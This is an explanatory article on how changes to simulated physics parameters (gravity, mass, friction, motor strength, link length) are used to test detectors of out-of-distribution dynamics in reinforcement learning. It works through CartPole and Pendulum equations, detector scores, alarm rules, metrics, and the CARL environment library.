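# Physics parameter shifts as tests of out-of-distribution dynamics detection

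## What a physics-shift test is

A physics-shift test checks, in simulation, whether a separate monitor detects a change in the physical conditions a controller was trained under. The tester alters a parameter such as mass, friction or gravity, usually partway through a run, then records whether and when the monitor raises an alarm and how much worse the controller does. The controller is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a reward after each action, and adjusts towards actions that earn more. Much of this training happens in simulators that keep the physical parameters fixed across all trials. Outside the simulator these parameters change, for example when a robot arm picks up a heavier box or a dry floor gets wet, and a controller trained under the old values goes on producing actions with no sign that anything is wrong.

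CartPole is the smallest common example. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a documentation page from a widely used library of reinforcement-learning tasks, describes a cart on a frictionless track with an upright pole attached by an unpowered hinge. At each step the controller reads four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) and pushes the cart left or right. Gymnasium awards one point per step and ends the run when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. *package fehu*, a port of the task to the OCaml programming language, lists the default gravity as 9.8 and the time step as 0.02 seconds.

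Suppose a trained controller balances the pole for 200 steps, or four seconds. At step 200 the tester raises gravity from 9.8 to 11 and changes nothing else. Gravity is not one of the four numbers, but the pole now tips a little faster from any given angle. Suppose the pole is at rest, leaning about 3 degrees, and the cart is pushed towards the lean. By the standard equations of motion, one step changes the pole's angular velocity by about 0.28 radians per second under normal gravity. The extra gravity alters that change by about 0.002, or less than 1%. A detector has to flag differences of that size.

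That run illustrates most of the terms. The simulator with gravity at 9.8 is the nominal environment. The controller is called a frozen policy because it no longer learns. Step 200 is the onset of the shift, and the shift magnitude can be expressed as a ratio of 1.12 or a difference of 1.2.

### The part of the problem that changes

The usual formal description is the Markov decision process. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, write it as a tuple $(S, A, r, f, \mu_0)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. The reward function $r$ assigns a number to each state and action, and $\mu_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The transition function $f$ takes the current state and action and returns the next state. If the world is partly random, a probability distribution $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ replaces $f$. "Markov" means that the current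 state and action determine the next state, or its probabilities, without any earlier history.

A policy $\pi$ maps states to actions. An episode is one run from a starting state to a failure, a success or a time limit. Its return is the total reward collected, which is at most 500 in CartPole. Training usually maximises a discounted return, $\sum_k \gamma^k r(s_k, a_k)$, in which a factor $\gamma$ below 1 gives later rewards less weight.

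A physics shift replaces $f$ with a different function $f'$ at the onset, while the states, actions, rewards, starting distribution and frozen policy stay the same. The context is the set of physical parameters that select one $f$ from the family of possible functions. Haider and colleagues formally define context so that the reward and starting distribution can vary with it too. A clean test holds both fixed, because otherwise a drop in return could come from a changed reward rather than changed physics.

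Leaving gravity out of the state is harmless while gravity is constant, because a learner can learn its effect through interaction. Haider and colleagues point out that once gravity can change, the state no longer contains everything that matters and the environment becomes partially observable. A policy that maps the current four state values to a push will give the same push for the same values even if gravity has changed.

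A change in physics is also different from a new state. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant et al., 2025) distinguishes an agent that reaches a state it rarely met in training from an agent placed in an environment with a different transition function. Either can happen without the other. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chobanov, 2023) gives the example of a small grid world in which the agent visits every square during training. If the moves between squares then change, the agent meets new transitions but no new states.

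### Changed physics and broken sensors

A faulty sensor can produce data that look much like changed physics, so researchers have had to give the two different names. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) calls a disturbance sensory if it changes the agent's observations but not the underlying dynamics, and semantic if it changes the transition function. Gravity, mass and friction shifts are all semantic. The word comes from image classification, where a semantic shift means new classes of object, and doesn't refer to meaning here. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) had earlier used the plainer terms "sensor-injected" and "dynamics-injected" for much the same distinction.

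*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) had defined the whole problem as detecting severe perturbations of the decision process. Nasvytis and colleagues changed the labels because, they argued, this definition left no proper name for corrupted observations, which many earlier papers had studied. They also wanted a term for each kind of change because the two can occur together. For a self-driving car in a hailstorm, ice adds noise to the camera images and makes the road slippery.

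The labels describe the cause of a shift, which the recorded data may not reveal. If the pole-angle reading in CartPole is 10% too high, the pole still obeys the old physics, but the policy acts on the wrong angle and the whole run changes. An actuator fault that leaves a motor at half strength, by contrast, is a physics shift even though gravity and mass stay the same. A given command now leads to a different next state, so the transition function, measured from the command, has changed.

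### The bodies and the engines

Most tests use a few standard tasks. Besides CartPole, these include Pendulum, in which the policy must swing up a single rod on a powered pivot and hold it upright, and Acrobot, in which it must swing the free end of a two-link chain above a set height using only a motor at the middle joint. In LunarLander, the policy must land a small craft on a pad. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) lists the task's eight state variables (position, velocity, tilt, rate of turn and a contact flag for each leg) and its four actions, which are to do nothing or to fire the left, main or right engine.

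The simulated robots are more complicated. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner confined to a vertical plane. Hopper has one leg and Walker2D has two. Both also move in a vertical plane, and both can fall over. Ant walks on four legs in three dimensions. Reacher is a two-joint arm that moves its fingertip to a target.

These robots need a physics engine, a program that computes at every step how jointed bodies move under forces and contacts. MuJoCo is an engine designed for model-based control. Bullet is an engine for both games and robotics, and researchers usually use it through a Python module called PyBullet. Danesh and Fern use Bullet versions of Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D. Ant in Bullet and Ant in MuJoCo are different environments despite the shared name, so a detection score from one does not apply to the other.

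### How detectors work

The detectors below learn only from nominal runs because they are meant to catch changes that nobody foresaw. Each detector gives every time step an anomaly score, with higher scores for more unusual steps.

A prediction-error detector learns the transition function and then compares what it predicts with what happens. The best-known one is PEDM, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model that Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023. By Chobanov's account, a neural network takes the current state and action and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over the next state. Several such networks form an ensemble, each with different initial weights and a different resample of the training data. At test time every network draws a number of sample next states. Mittag and colleagues write the score as

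$$z_t = \min_{m,k} \left\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1}^{(m,k)} \right\rVert^2$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the observed next state and $\hat{s}_{t+1}^{(m,k)}$ is sample $k$ from network $m$. Taking the minimum makes the score lenient, because one good guess among all the samples is enough to keep it low. In the gravity example, a model that predicted the nominal motion perfectly would score about 0.000004 on the step described above, so detection there depends on whether the model's ordinary errors are smaller still. Chobanov describes the original slightly differently: it averages the squared error over each network's samples first, and only then takes the minimum across networks. Anyone comparing published PEDM numbers should check which version produced them.

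Danesh and Fern's own detector, a recurrent network called RIQN, can predict several steps ahead from the history of observations. A longer horizon can help with slow changes, but it also delays the alarm. A prediction ten steps ahead can't be checked until ten steps have passed, so the alarm comes at least ten steps late.

Uncertainty-based detectors measure uncertainty in the policy's own networks instead of modeling the dynamics. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) tests three variants. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input through the network many times, switching off random units each time, and uses the spread of the outputs as the score. DropConnect switches off random connections instead. An ensemble uses several copies of the network trained from different initial weights, and the score is how much their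 outputs differ, for example in the estimated value of pushing left. The spread should be small where training data were plentiful and larger elsewhere.

The score's input is the current state, so under a physics shift it can rise only after the new physics has carried the body into an unfamiliar state. Disagreement within an ensemble of dynamics models, which Mittag and colleagues also include, has the same weakness because it depends on the current state and action, not on what the body does next.

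DEXTER, from Nasvytis and colleagues, treats the observations as time series. It computes statistics such as peaks, medians, autocorrelations and frequency content from the last ten steps of each state variable. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports that there are 794 of these statistics and reduces them to two. DEXTER trains one isolation forest per state variable to score the statistics, then averages the scores. An isolation forest is a collection of random decision trees that split the data until each point stands alone, and a point that separates after few splits counts as anomalous. DEXTER has no model of the dynamics and does not use the actions, but it can detect patterns that span several steps.

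A score is not yet an alarm. The simplest rule fires when a single score crosses a threshold. CUSUM, the cumulative-sum rule that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small excesses instead:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + A_t - \bar{A})$$

Here $A_t$ is the current anomaly score and $\bar{A}$ is its average on nominal runs. The detector raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If a shift raises the average score from 0.50 to 0.60 and $\tau$ is 2, the sum grows by about 0.1 per step and the alarm comes after roughly 20 steps, even if no single score looks odd. Mittag and colleagues also subtract a slack term $k$ at each step to keep ordinary noise from accumulating. With $k = 0.05$, the same alarm takes about 40 steps, and a shift that raises the score by less than 0.05 may never trigger one.

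Nasvytis and colleagues choose $\tau$ so that a target share of nominal episodes, 1% in their experiments, would cross it. Their published pseudocode calibrates $\tau$ on a running sum without the reset to zero, but applies it at test time to a sum with the reset. The sum with the reset is never smaller and often larger, so the real false alarm rate will probably exceed the target. Calibrating with the same formula that runs at test time avoids this.

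### Scoring a detector

Three numbers recur throughout the literature. Here is a ten-step run with onset at step 6:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | old | old | old | old | old | new | new | new | new | new |
| Score | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, and calculating it doesn't require a threshold. Five new-physics steps and five old-physics steps make 25 pairs, and the new-physics step has the higher score in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 0.88. Chance would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

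Detection delay and false alarm rate both require a threshold. With a threshold of 4.5, the first alarm comes at step 8, two steps after the change, and none of the five normal steps triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold to 3.2 reduces the delay to zero, but step 3 now triggers a false alarm, a rate of 20%. The zero delay is also somewhat misleading, because a system that halts at its first alarm would stop at step 3, before the physics changed.

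Papers count false alarms differently. Danesh and Fern report the fraction of nominal time steps with an alarm, while Nasvytis and colleagues' 1% target applies to whole episodes. If steps were independent, a 1% rate per step would produce at least one false alarm in more than 99% of 500-step episodes. Real scores are correlated from step to step, which lowers that figure, but a per-step rate that looks small can still make a monitor unusable. Average delays are also hard to interpret because both Nasvytis and colleagues and Mittag and colleagues count a missed shift as the longest possible delay, so a mean of 150 steps could come from a slow detector or from a fast one that often misses shifts.

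### Why the change comes in the middle

Some researchers alter the physics before the episode begins, which is simpler than changing it partway through. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro run trained agents in versions of CartPole and Pendulum that differ from the first step, and Haider and colleagues' 2024 experiments start a robot arm in front of a box that is already twenty times too heavy. Danesh and Fern instead run the policy in the nominal environment and switch to the altered one at a random step. Nasvytis and colleagues also introduce the change at a random step, while Mittag and colleagues introduce it at step 166 of 500.

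A shift that begins mid-episode tests a detector differently from one present at the start. The detector first receives a stretch of normal behaviour, so it can raise a false alarm before the shift, and the detection delay has a definite starting point. Some scores also mix old and new physics just after the shift, because they are computed over a window of recent steps. DEXTER's window is ten steps long, so it still contains data from the old physics for the first several steps after onset.

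When the physics changes mid-episode, the policy also enters the new physics in a state it reached under the old. A box that is far too heavy from the start may never leave the table, whereas one that gains weight mid-lift can fall. A hopping robot might be on the ground or halfway through a jump when friction changes, and the same change could be trivial in one case and topple it in the other. Even a complete failure lowers the return less, because a CartPole policy that drops the pole soon after a shift at step 200 has already earned 200 points.

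### What an alarm is for

An alarm is useful only if something can act on it. The simplest response is to stop. Nasvytis and colleagues' detector halts the run as soon as its sum crosses the threshold, and they give the example of a car that parks at the roadside. The system can also hand control to a fallback policy, a simpler controller that abandons the task to keep the machine safe. Haider and colleagues' fallback for their robot arm is to stay still, which would be a poor choice for LunarLander because a lander that does nothing in mid-air falls. The system can also ask a person to take over, as Aljaafari and colleagues suggest for a car that meets roads unlike those it trained on.

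All of these take time to work, so Haider and colleagues measure the buffer time, the number of steps between the alarm and the harmful event it is meant to prevent. An alarm raised after the box has hit the floor is too late to be useful, but it still counts as a detection when computing AUROC. They also argue that a monitor should not intervene when the environment has changed only slightly and the policy still works. A robot that stops for every harmless change in friction would be impractical, so a tester has to measure how the shift affects the policy as well as whether the detector catches it.

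## What each physical parameter does to the motion

The simulator's equations of motion determine how much a new parameter value can change a single step, and in which states it has any effect. They therefore set the first limit on how much a physics shift can show in the data. The equations for CartPole and Pendulum are short enough to work through by hand.

### One step of CartPole

Facebook's *Source code for mtenv.envs.control.cartpole*, a variant of the task with adjustable physics, uses the same equations and default values as Gymnasium's version. At every step the simulator computes the pole's angular acceleration and the cart's acceleration:

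$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g\sin\theta - \cos\theta\,\dfrac{F + m_p l\,\dot\theta^2\sin\theta}{M}}{l\left(\dfrac43 - \dfrac{m_p\cos^2\theta}{M}\right)} \qquad\quad \ddot x = \frac{F + m_p l\,(\dot\theta^2\sin\theta - \ddot\theta\cos\theta)}{M}$$

Here $\theta$ is the pole's angle from upright, $x$ is the cart's position, and a dot marks a rate of change. Gravity $g$ is 9.8. The push $F$ is either +10 or −10. The pole's mass $m_p$ is 0.1, and the total mass $M$ is 1.1 because the cart adds 1.0. Half the pole's length, which the code calls "length", is $l$ = 0.5. Each step lasts 0.02 seconds, so the simulator multiplies both accelerations by 0.02 and adds the results to the velocities.

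At each step, the simulator moves the cart and the pole using their old velocities, then updates the velocities. A parameter shift therefore changes the two velocities on its first step, and the cart's position and the pole's angle one step later.

The pole is again at rest, leaning by 0.05 radians, the largest angle at which Gymnasium starts an episode by default, and the policy pushes the cart towards the lean. The earlier gravity shift from 9.8 to 11, a 12% increase, changes the pole's angular velocity after one step by about 0.0019 radians per second. Raising the push by only 10% changes it by about 0.029, roughly fifteen times as much.

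The reason is easier to see if the two equations are combined into one:

$$\tfrac43\, l\,\ddot\theta = g\sin\theta - \ddot x\cos\theta$$

The push accelerates the cart at about 9.7 metres per second squared, almost the same as gravity. But when the pole leans by 0.05 radians, only a twentieth of gravity acts to tip it, while nearly all of the cart's acceleration acts to right it.

The same calculation for a 10% increase in each parameter, from the same state, gives these differences from the nominal step:

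| Parameter raised by 10% | Pole's angular velocity (rad/s) | Cart's velocity (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Push force, 10 to 11 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| Cart mass, 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Half-length of pole, 0.5 to 0.55 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Gravity, 9.8 to 10.78 | 0.0016 | 0.0001 |
| Pole mass, 0.1 to 0.11 | 0.0008 | 0.0005 |

The same percentage change therefore affects the motion by different amounts depending on the parameter. The pole's mass is the extreme case, since the heaviest pole in Facebook's variant, 90% heavier than normal, changes the step by 0.007 radians per second, less than a third of the change from a 10% heavier cart. A detector that squares its residuals, as PEDM does, widens these differences. With a perfect model of the nominal physics, the 10% stronger push would score about 0.0012 on this step, roughly 300 times the score for gravity at 11.

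The size of the effect also depends on the state. When the pole is exactly upright, a change in gravity does not affect the next step. At 12 degrees, where the episode ends, setting gravity to 11 changes the next step by 0.008, while the stronger push still changes it by about 0.029. A good policy keeps the pole near upright, where a gravity shift is hardest to detect.

### Pendulum reverses the order

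Moens, in *Pendulum*, a tutorial that rebuilds Gymnasium's task from scratch, gives the update as

$$\dot\theta_{t+1} = \dot\theta_t + \left(\frac{3g}{2L}\sin\theta_t + \frac{3}{mL^2}\,u_t\right)\Delta t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \dot\theta_{t+1}\,\Delta t$$

where $u$ is the torque from the motor, $m$ is the rod's mass, $L$ is its full length and $\theta = 0$ is upright. The defaults are $g = 10$, $m = 1$, $L = 1$ and a time step $\Delta t$ of 0.05 seconds. The simulator cuts the torque to between −2 and 2 and the angular velocity to between −8 and 8. Unlike CartPole, it moves the rod with the new velocity, so a shift reaches the angle on its first step.

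When the rod is horizontal, gravity changes its angular velocity by 0.75 radians per second in one step, while the motor at full torque can change it by only 0.30, so the policy has to swing the rod up instead of lifting it directly. In that position, 10% more gravity adds 0.075 radians per second to the change in one step, and 10% more torque adds at most 0.03. Gravity matters more than the motor here, but the push mattered far more than gravity in CartPole, so a ranking of parameters by visibility in one environment can't be carried over to another.

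Mass appears only in the torque term. Gravity pulls harder on a heavier rod, but the rod is harder to turn in the same proportion, so with the motor off it swings the same way at any mass. Once the policy has balanced the rod, both terms in the bracket are close to zero because the angle and the motor torque are nearly zero. A change in gravity, mass, length or motor strength then has almost no detectable effect until something disturbs the balance. In CartPole, by contrast, the policy must push with the full force of 10 at every step, so a change in that force or in the cart's mass shows up at once.

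The speed limit can also hide a shift. A rod that falls freely from upright reaches about 7.7 radians per second at the bottom. With gravity at 11 it would reach about 8.1, and the simulator would cut this to 8.

In *CARL*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2021) trained policies on Pendulum while varying gravity, mass, length, time step or maximum speed, one at a time and with the same relative spread for each. Changes in gravity, length and mass affected the policies' final performance more than changes in the time step did. The time step and maximum speed are simulator settings rather than physical properties, so changing them does not imitate any event in the world.

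### The equation behind the robots

HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant have too many joints for a formula that fits on one line, but a single matrix equation covers them all. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the engine's documentation, writes it as

$$M(q)\,\dot v + c(q, v) = \tau + J(q)^{\mathsf T} f$$

The vector $q$ holds the positions of the joints and $v$ their velocities. The inertia matrix $M$ describes how strongly the body resists acceleration in each joint. The term $c$ combines gravity and the forces that arise from the body's own rotation. The term $\tau$ combines the forces from motors and from springs and damping in the joints. The vector $f$ holds the forces from contacts, joint limits and dry friction in the joints, and $J^{\mathsf T}$ converts these into forces on the joints.

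A mass shift changes $M$ and $c$. A gravity shift changes only $c$ directly, and an actuator shift changes $\tau$. Ground friction limits part of $f$. A link length shift changes $M$, $c$ and $J$.

### Gravity

Gravity acts on a robot at every time step, whether it is standing or in the air. During a jump, an extra 1.2 metres per second squared of gravity adds 0.012 metres per second of downward velocity every hundredth of a second, whatever the robot weighs. On the ground, stronger gravity presses the feet down harder, which increases the friction available to them.

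Changing the strength of gravity is a rather artificial way to imitate real events, though, because gravity varies by only about half a percent over the Earth's surface. Benjamins and colleagues use it to imitate landing on other planets, which is reasonable, but such landings are rare. Tilting gravity imitates a slope, which is much more common. A tilt of 5 degrees adds a sideways pull of 0.85 m/s² and reduces the downward pull by only 0.4%. A tester who wants gravity shifts to represent something a ground robot will meet would probably do better to change the direction than the strength.

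### Mass and inertia

Mass is how strongly a body resists being pushed, and inertia is how strongly it resists being turned. For an object of fixed shape, the two rise together, so doubling a rod's density doubles both. Pendulum keeps them consistent because its formula derives the inertia from $m$ and $L$, but a MuJoCo model stores them as separate numbers. If a tester doubles the mass of a robot's thigh without changing its inertia, the thigh becomes heavier to lift but stays as easy to spin as before.

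*MANGA* (Bharadhwaj, Yamaguchi and Maeda, 2019), a method for adapting policies to new physics, varies mass and inertia in Hopper, HalfCheetah and a humanoid, along with gravity, ground friction, joint stiffness and damping. Each parameter varies within a percentage range of its normal value. If the parameters vary independently, some bodies will have more mass and less inertia than normal. This hardly matters at 5%, but at larger magnitudes the test would include bodies that no ordinary load could produce.

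In practice, a mass shift usually comes from a payload, and its effect depends on where the payload is attached. If a 0.1-kilogram weight is fixed to the tip of the 1-kilogram Pendulum rod, the total mass rises by 10%, but the resistance to turning rises by 30%, because mass at the tip counts three times as much as mass spread along the rod. The motor loses 23% of its effect, and the rod falls about 8% more slowly. Raising $m$ by 10% in the simulator doesn't reproduce this, because it makes the whole rod denser. The motor then loses only 9% of its effect, and the rod falls as fast as before.

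### Friction

Gymnasium's CartPole and Pendulum have no friction, so a friction shift requires a new term in the equations, and its size can't be expressed as a percentage of the nominal value, which is zero. Campbell includes friction between cart and track in equations for an inverted pendulum on a cart, but neglects friction at the pivot because it is much smaller. *Cart-Pendulum Mathematical Model*, a draft description of a Quanser laboratory pendulum, includes both as drag that grows with speed. The pendulum in CSuite, another collection of control tasks, has this kind of drag at its joint. The drag is zero when the joint is still and greatest when it moves fastest, so its effect would show during the swing-up and vanish once the rod is balanced.

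MuJoCo also models dry friction in the joints, called "friction loss". This sets a maximum force that resists motion, even before the joint starts to move. It differs from contact friction, whose limit grows with the force pressing the two surfaces together. In practice, joint friction represents wear. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualize Me*, give the example of a badly maintained robot whose joints stiffen over time, so that the same movement takes more torque.

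Contact friction is what changes when a floor gets wet. The same paper describes a simulated task called Fetch in which different values of ground friction stand for grass, concrete and ice. The rule behind it is a limit. If $f_n$ is the force pressing a foot to the ground and $f_t$ is the sideways force on it, the ground can supply any sideways force up to

$$f_t \le \mu f_n$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. It equals the slope at which a flat object begins to slide, so a coefficient of 0.5 means the object slides on anything steeper than about 27 degrees.

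Suppose a foot presses down with 100 newtons and pushes back with 40. With a friction coefficient of 1.0, the ground can supply up to 100 newtons of friction, so the foot holds. Halving the coefficient lowers the limit to 50 newtons, and the foot still holds. Reducing it by 70%, to 0.3, lowers the limit to 30 newtons, so the foot slips and the whole stride changes. MuJoCo makes its contacts slightly soft, so halving the coefficient may still alter the motion slightly, but the main effect begins when the foot starts to slide.

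The friction coefficient has no effect while the foot is in the air, because MuJoCo computes a contact force only when two surfaces come within a small set distance of each other. If friction shifts while Hopper is mid-jump, the change can't appear in the data until Hopper lands, and then only if the policy pushes hard enough sideways. With a cautious gait the change may never appear, even if Hopper would fall on the same floor with a faster gait.

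### Actuator strength

A real motor weakens when its battery runs down or its parts wear out. In CartPole the corresponding parameter is the push force. In MuJoCo it is usually the gain, the number that multiplies the policy's command to give a force. MuJoCo's formula for a simple actuator is

$$p = a\,u + b_0 + b_1\,\ell + b_2\,\dot\ell$$

where $p$ is the force, $u$ the command, $a$ the gain, and $\ell$ the actuator's current length or angle.

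Halving $a$ alone halves the motor's strength if the command is a torque, but changes where the joint settles if the command is a target angle. For example, if $a = 100$ and $b_1 = -100$, the force is $100(u - \ell)$, and the joint settles at the commanded angle when no load acts on it. Halving $a$ alone changes the force to $50u - 100\ell$, so the joint settles at half the commanded angle, which imitates a badly calibrated motor. To imitate a weak motor, the tester has to halve $b_1$ as well.

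Torque limits can hide an actuator shift. Suppose a policy commands a torque of 3 from a motor limited to 2. A motor that delivers only 80% of each command would produce 2.4, but the limit cuts this to 2, so the robot moves exactly as before. The weakness affects the motion only when the command is below 2.5. Lowering the limit from 2 to 1.5 instead affects only commands above 1.5, which a policy may issue rarely, for instance to recover from a stumble. A tester who reports "a 25% weaker motor" should say whether they scaled the torque or lowered the limit.

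Facebook's CartPole variant multiplies the push by a random number between −1 and 1. In about half of the tasks it generates, the number is negative and the command to push left pushes the cart right, which is more like a wiring fault than a weak motor.

### Link length

In CartPole, a longer pole rotates more slowly in response to both gravity and the push. At the moment shown in the table above, the pole's length doesn't affect the cart's velocity, because the pole isn't yet turning and a longer pole's smaller angular acceleration exactly offsets its greater length.

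For a robot with feet, changing a leg's length changes geometry as well as dynamics, because the same joint angles put the foot in a different place. Suppose the foot of a straight 1-metre leg just touches the ground. If the leg grows by 10% while the hip stays where it is, the foot is 10 centimetres below the floor, and the physics engine applies a large contact force. A detector that flags this change is detecting the collision, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would notice a leg that had been too long from the start. Even after the body settles, the longer leg touches down earlier in each stride and carries the torso higher.

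A change in limb size is the hardest shift to match to an event, because limbs don't grow during a task. The closest cases are an arm that picks up a tool, a limb that bends or breaks, and a policy moved to a second robot with slightly different dimensions. The first two would normally change the mass as well.

### Shifts that mimic one another

In Pendulum, doubling the mass produces exactly the same motion as halving the torque, because the mass appears only in the term $3u/(mL^2)$ and both changes halve that term. This is true at every angle and speed, so no amount of data on the rod's motion can distinguish the two changes.

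To match the effect of doubling the mass, the tester must halve the torque after the simulator has applied its limit of 2. Lowering the limit to 1 would be a different shift because it would leave smaller torques unchanged. Halving a command within the limit before it reaches the simulator would produce the same motion as doubling the mass but a slightly higher return, because Gymnasium's *Pendulum* subtracts 0.001 times the squared torque from the reward at each step.

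The motion of the rod depends on only two numbers, $3g/(2L)$ and $3k/(mL^2)$, where $k$ is the fraction of the torque that reaches the joint. Four physical parameters determine these two numbers, so many combinations produce the same motion. For example, a rod 10% longer moves exactly like a rod of normal length with a mass of 1.21 and gravity of 9.09. The observations don't reveal the length either, because the policy receives the cosine and sine of the angle, not the position of the tip in metres.

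In CartPole, doubling both masses has exactly the same effect on the motion as halving the force. Every mass in the equations appears either in the ratio $m_p/M$, which stays the same when both masses double, or in $F/M$, which halves.

The rule applies almost unchanged to the jointed robots. Doubling every mass and inertia doubles $M$ and $c$ in the matrix equation, which has the same effect as halving every motor force. This remains true with contact friction, because its limit is a ratio of two forces. Springs, damping and dry friction in the joints make the two changes differ, since they keep their old strength while the body gets heavier. In a robot with weak damping, the difference could be too small to detect.

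Other pairs match for only a single step. In the CartPole state used above, a 10% heavier cart moves exactly like a normal cart with an 8.9% weaker push, because some of the force goes into accelerating the extra mass. The equivalent reduction in force depends on the cart's acceleration, so it varies slightly from state to state. With the pole at rest, it stays between 8.7% and 9.0% at every angle up to the 12-degree limit. Telling the two changes apart would take many steps and a very accurate model.

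Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue for this reason that parameters such as friction and gravity have to be estimated from sequences rather than isolated transitions, and they use sequences of 50 steps. The argument is strongest for friction, since a single transition in mid-air carries no information about the floor. It is weaker for gravity, because if only gravity can have changed, one accurate transition with the pole off vertical is enough to calculate it. Longer sequences also don't help when two parameter changes produce exactly the same motion. Their parameter list doesn't include motor strength, so a method built on it would presumably misidentify a weak motor as a heavy body.

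A detector can therefore detect a change without identifying its cause. Some causes do affect the state variables differently. In the table above, a stronger push disturbs both the pole and the cart, while a longer pole at first disturbs only the pole. PEDM loses this difference when it adds the squared residuals into one score, so a tester who wants a diagnosis should record each variable's residual separately. When two parameter changes produce exactly the same motion, separate residuals can't distinguish them either, and the robot needs another sensor. For example, a torque sensor at the joint would read low if the motor had weakened and normal if the load had grown.

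## Choosing an environment: CARL, the Real-World RL suite and others

In CartPole, a tester can shift the physics by editing one number. For a jointed robot, it is easier to start from a library that already exposes masses, friction and motor strength as settings. Danesh and Fern built their altered Bullet robots to score detectors, and Mittag and colleagues built OOD-RL-Bench for the same purpose. The libraries below are mostly meant for training policies that cope with changed physics, so their parameters tend to change between episodes, and some libraries show the new values to the policy. A detector test needs the parameters to change during an episode and the new values to stay hidden.

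### CARL and the contextual decision process

CARL, the library behind Benjamins and colleagues' Pendulum experiments, treats a task as a family of related decision processes. The formal name is a contextual Markov decision process. For a context $c$ drawn from a distribution $p_C$, the family is

$$\mathcal{M} = \{M_c\}_{c \sim p_C}, \qquad M_c = (S, A, r_c, f_c, \mu_{0,c})$$

The subscripts mark the parts that may vary with the context. Benjamins and colleagues note that the hidden-parameter decision process, a narrower version, keeps the reward fixed, as a physics-shift test should.

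They also show why a policy that can't see the context may be unable to do well in every context. For any two contexts, either one policy is optimal in both, or the best action differs in at least one state. Facebook's CartPole variant, which reverses the push in about half of its tasks, is an extreme example of the second case, because the command that keeps the pole upright in one version topples it in the other.

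Benjamins and colleagues call the resulting loss the optimality gap:

$$\mathcal{OG} = \mathbb{E}_{p_C}\left[G_{c,\pi^*} - G_{c,\pi}\right]$$

Here $G_{c,\pi}$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$, and $G_{c,\pi^*}$ is the best return possible there. New physics can lower the return both by making the task harder for any policy and by making the old policy wrong. The gap between the two returns isolates the second effect. Since the best possible return is rarely known, they estimate it by training a separate policy for each context.

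### What CARL lets a tester change

Benjamins and colleagues released version 1.1.1 of CARL in June 2025. It covers Gym's classic control tasks (CartPole, Pendulum, Acrobot and MountainCar), the Box2D tasks (LunarLander, BipedalWalker and CarRacing), Google's Brax robots, several robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, generated Super Mario levels, and an RNA design task. CARL's Ant and HalfCheetah run in Brax, a different physics engine from MuJoCo and Bullet.

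Across these environments, Benjamins and colleagues count 145 adjustable quantities, which they call context features. About 99% of them affect the dynamics and 4% affect the reward. The Brax task Fetch, where a body has to reach a target area, has nine. Seven are physical, listed here with their default values: joint stiffness (5000), joint damping (35), general angular damping (−0.05), ground friction (0.6), gravity (−9.8), actuator strength (300) and torso mass (1.0). The other two, the target's distance and radius, change the goal, so a tester should keep them fixed.

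Benjamins and colleagues chose each feature's bounds to preserve the task's purpose, so they don't indicate a sensible shift magnitude. Fetch's gravity, for example, must pull downwards with at least 0.1 metres per second squared, or the body would float away. Its friction has no bounds, so even a negative coefficient is allowed. In CartPole, push force, both masses and pole length can each range from a tenth of the default to ten times the default.

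Several details in the feature lists matter to a tester:

- CARL's CartPole starts its state values between −0.1 and 0.1 by default, twice Gymnasium's range. A policy trained in Gymnasium would meet unfamiliar starting states in CARL before any physics had changed.
- The push force in CartPole is an integer. Taken literally, that makes 10% the smallest possible shift from the default of 10.
- AutoML's *CARL Classic Control Environments*, a page by the research group that maintains the library, mentions friction as an example of a context feature. None of the published lists for the four classic tasks includes it.
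- HalfCheetah has no actuator-strength feature, although Ant and Fetch do.
- Acrobot lists the masses of its links and their moment of inertia separately, so a mass shift has to change both.
- The DeepMind Control walker has settings for wind, but MuJoCo computes wind forces from the density and viscosity of the surrounding medium. Both are listed as 0.00 by default, so wind alone would have little or no effect.

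BipedalWalker and LunarLander have separate settings for horizontal and vertical gravity, so the tilted gravity recommended earlier is easy to set up. With BipedalWalker's default gravity of 10, a horizontal component of 0.87 and a vertical component of 9.96 imitate a slope of 5 degrees.

### How policies fared in changed contexts

The CARL experiment closest to a physics-shift test used a policy trained only on the default Pendulum. Benjamins and colleagues multiplied one feature at a time by 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2.2, and ran ten episodes at each value. The policy did poorly at several values of gravity, rod length, time step and maximum speed. Changes in the starting angle or starting velocity hardly affected its performance.

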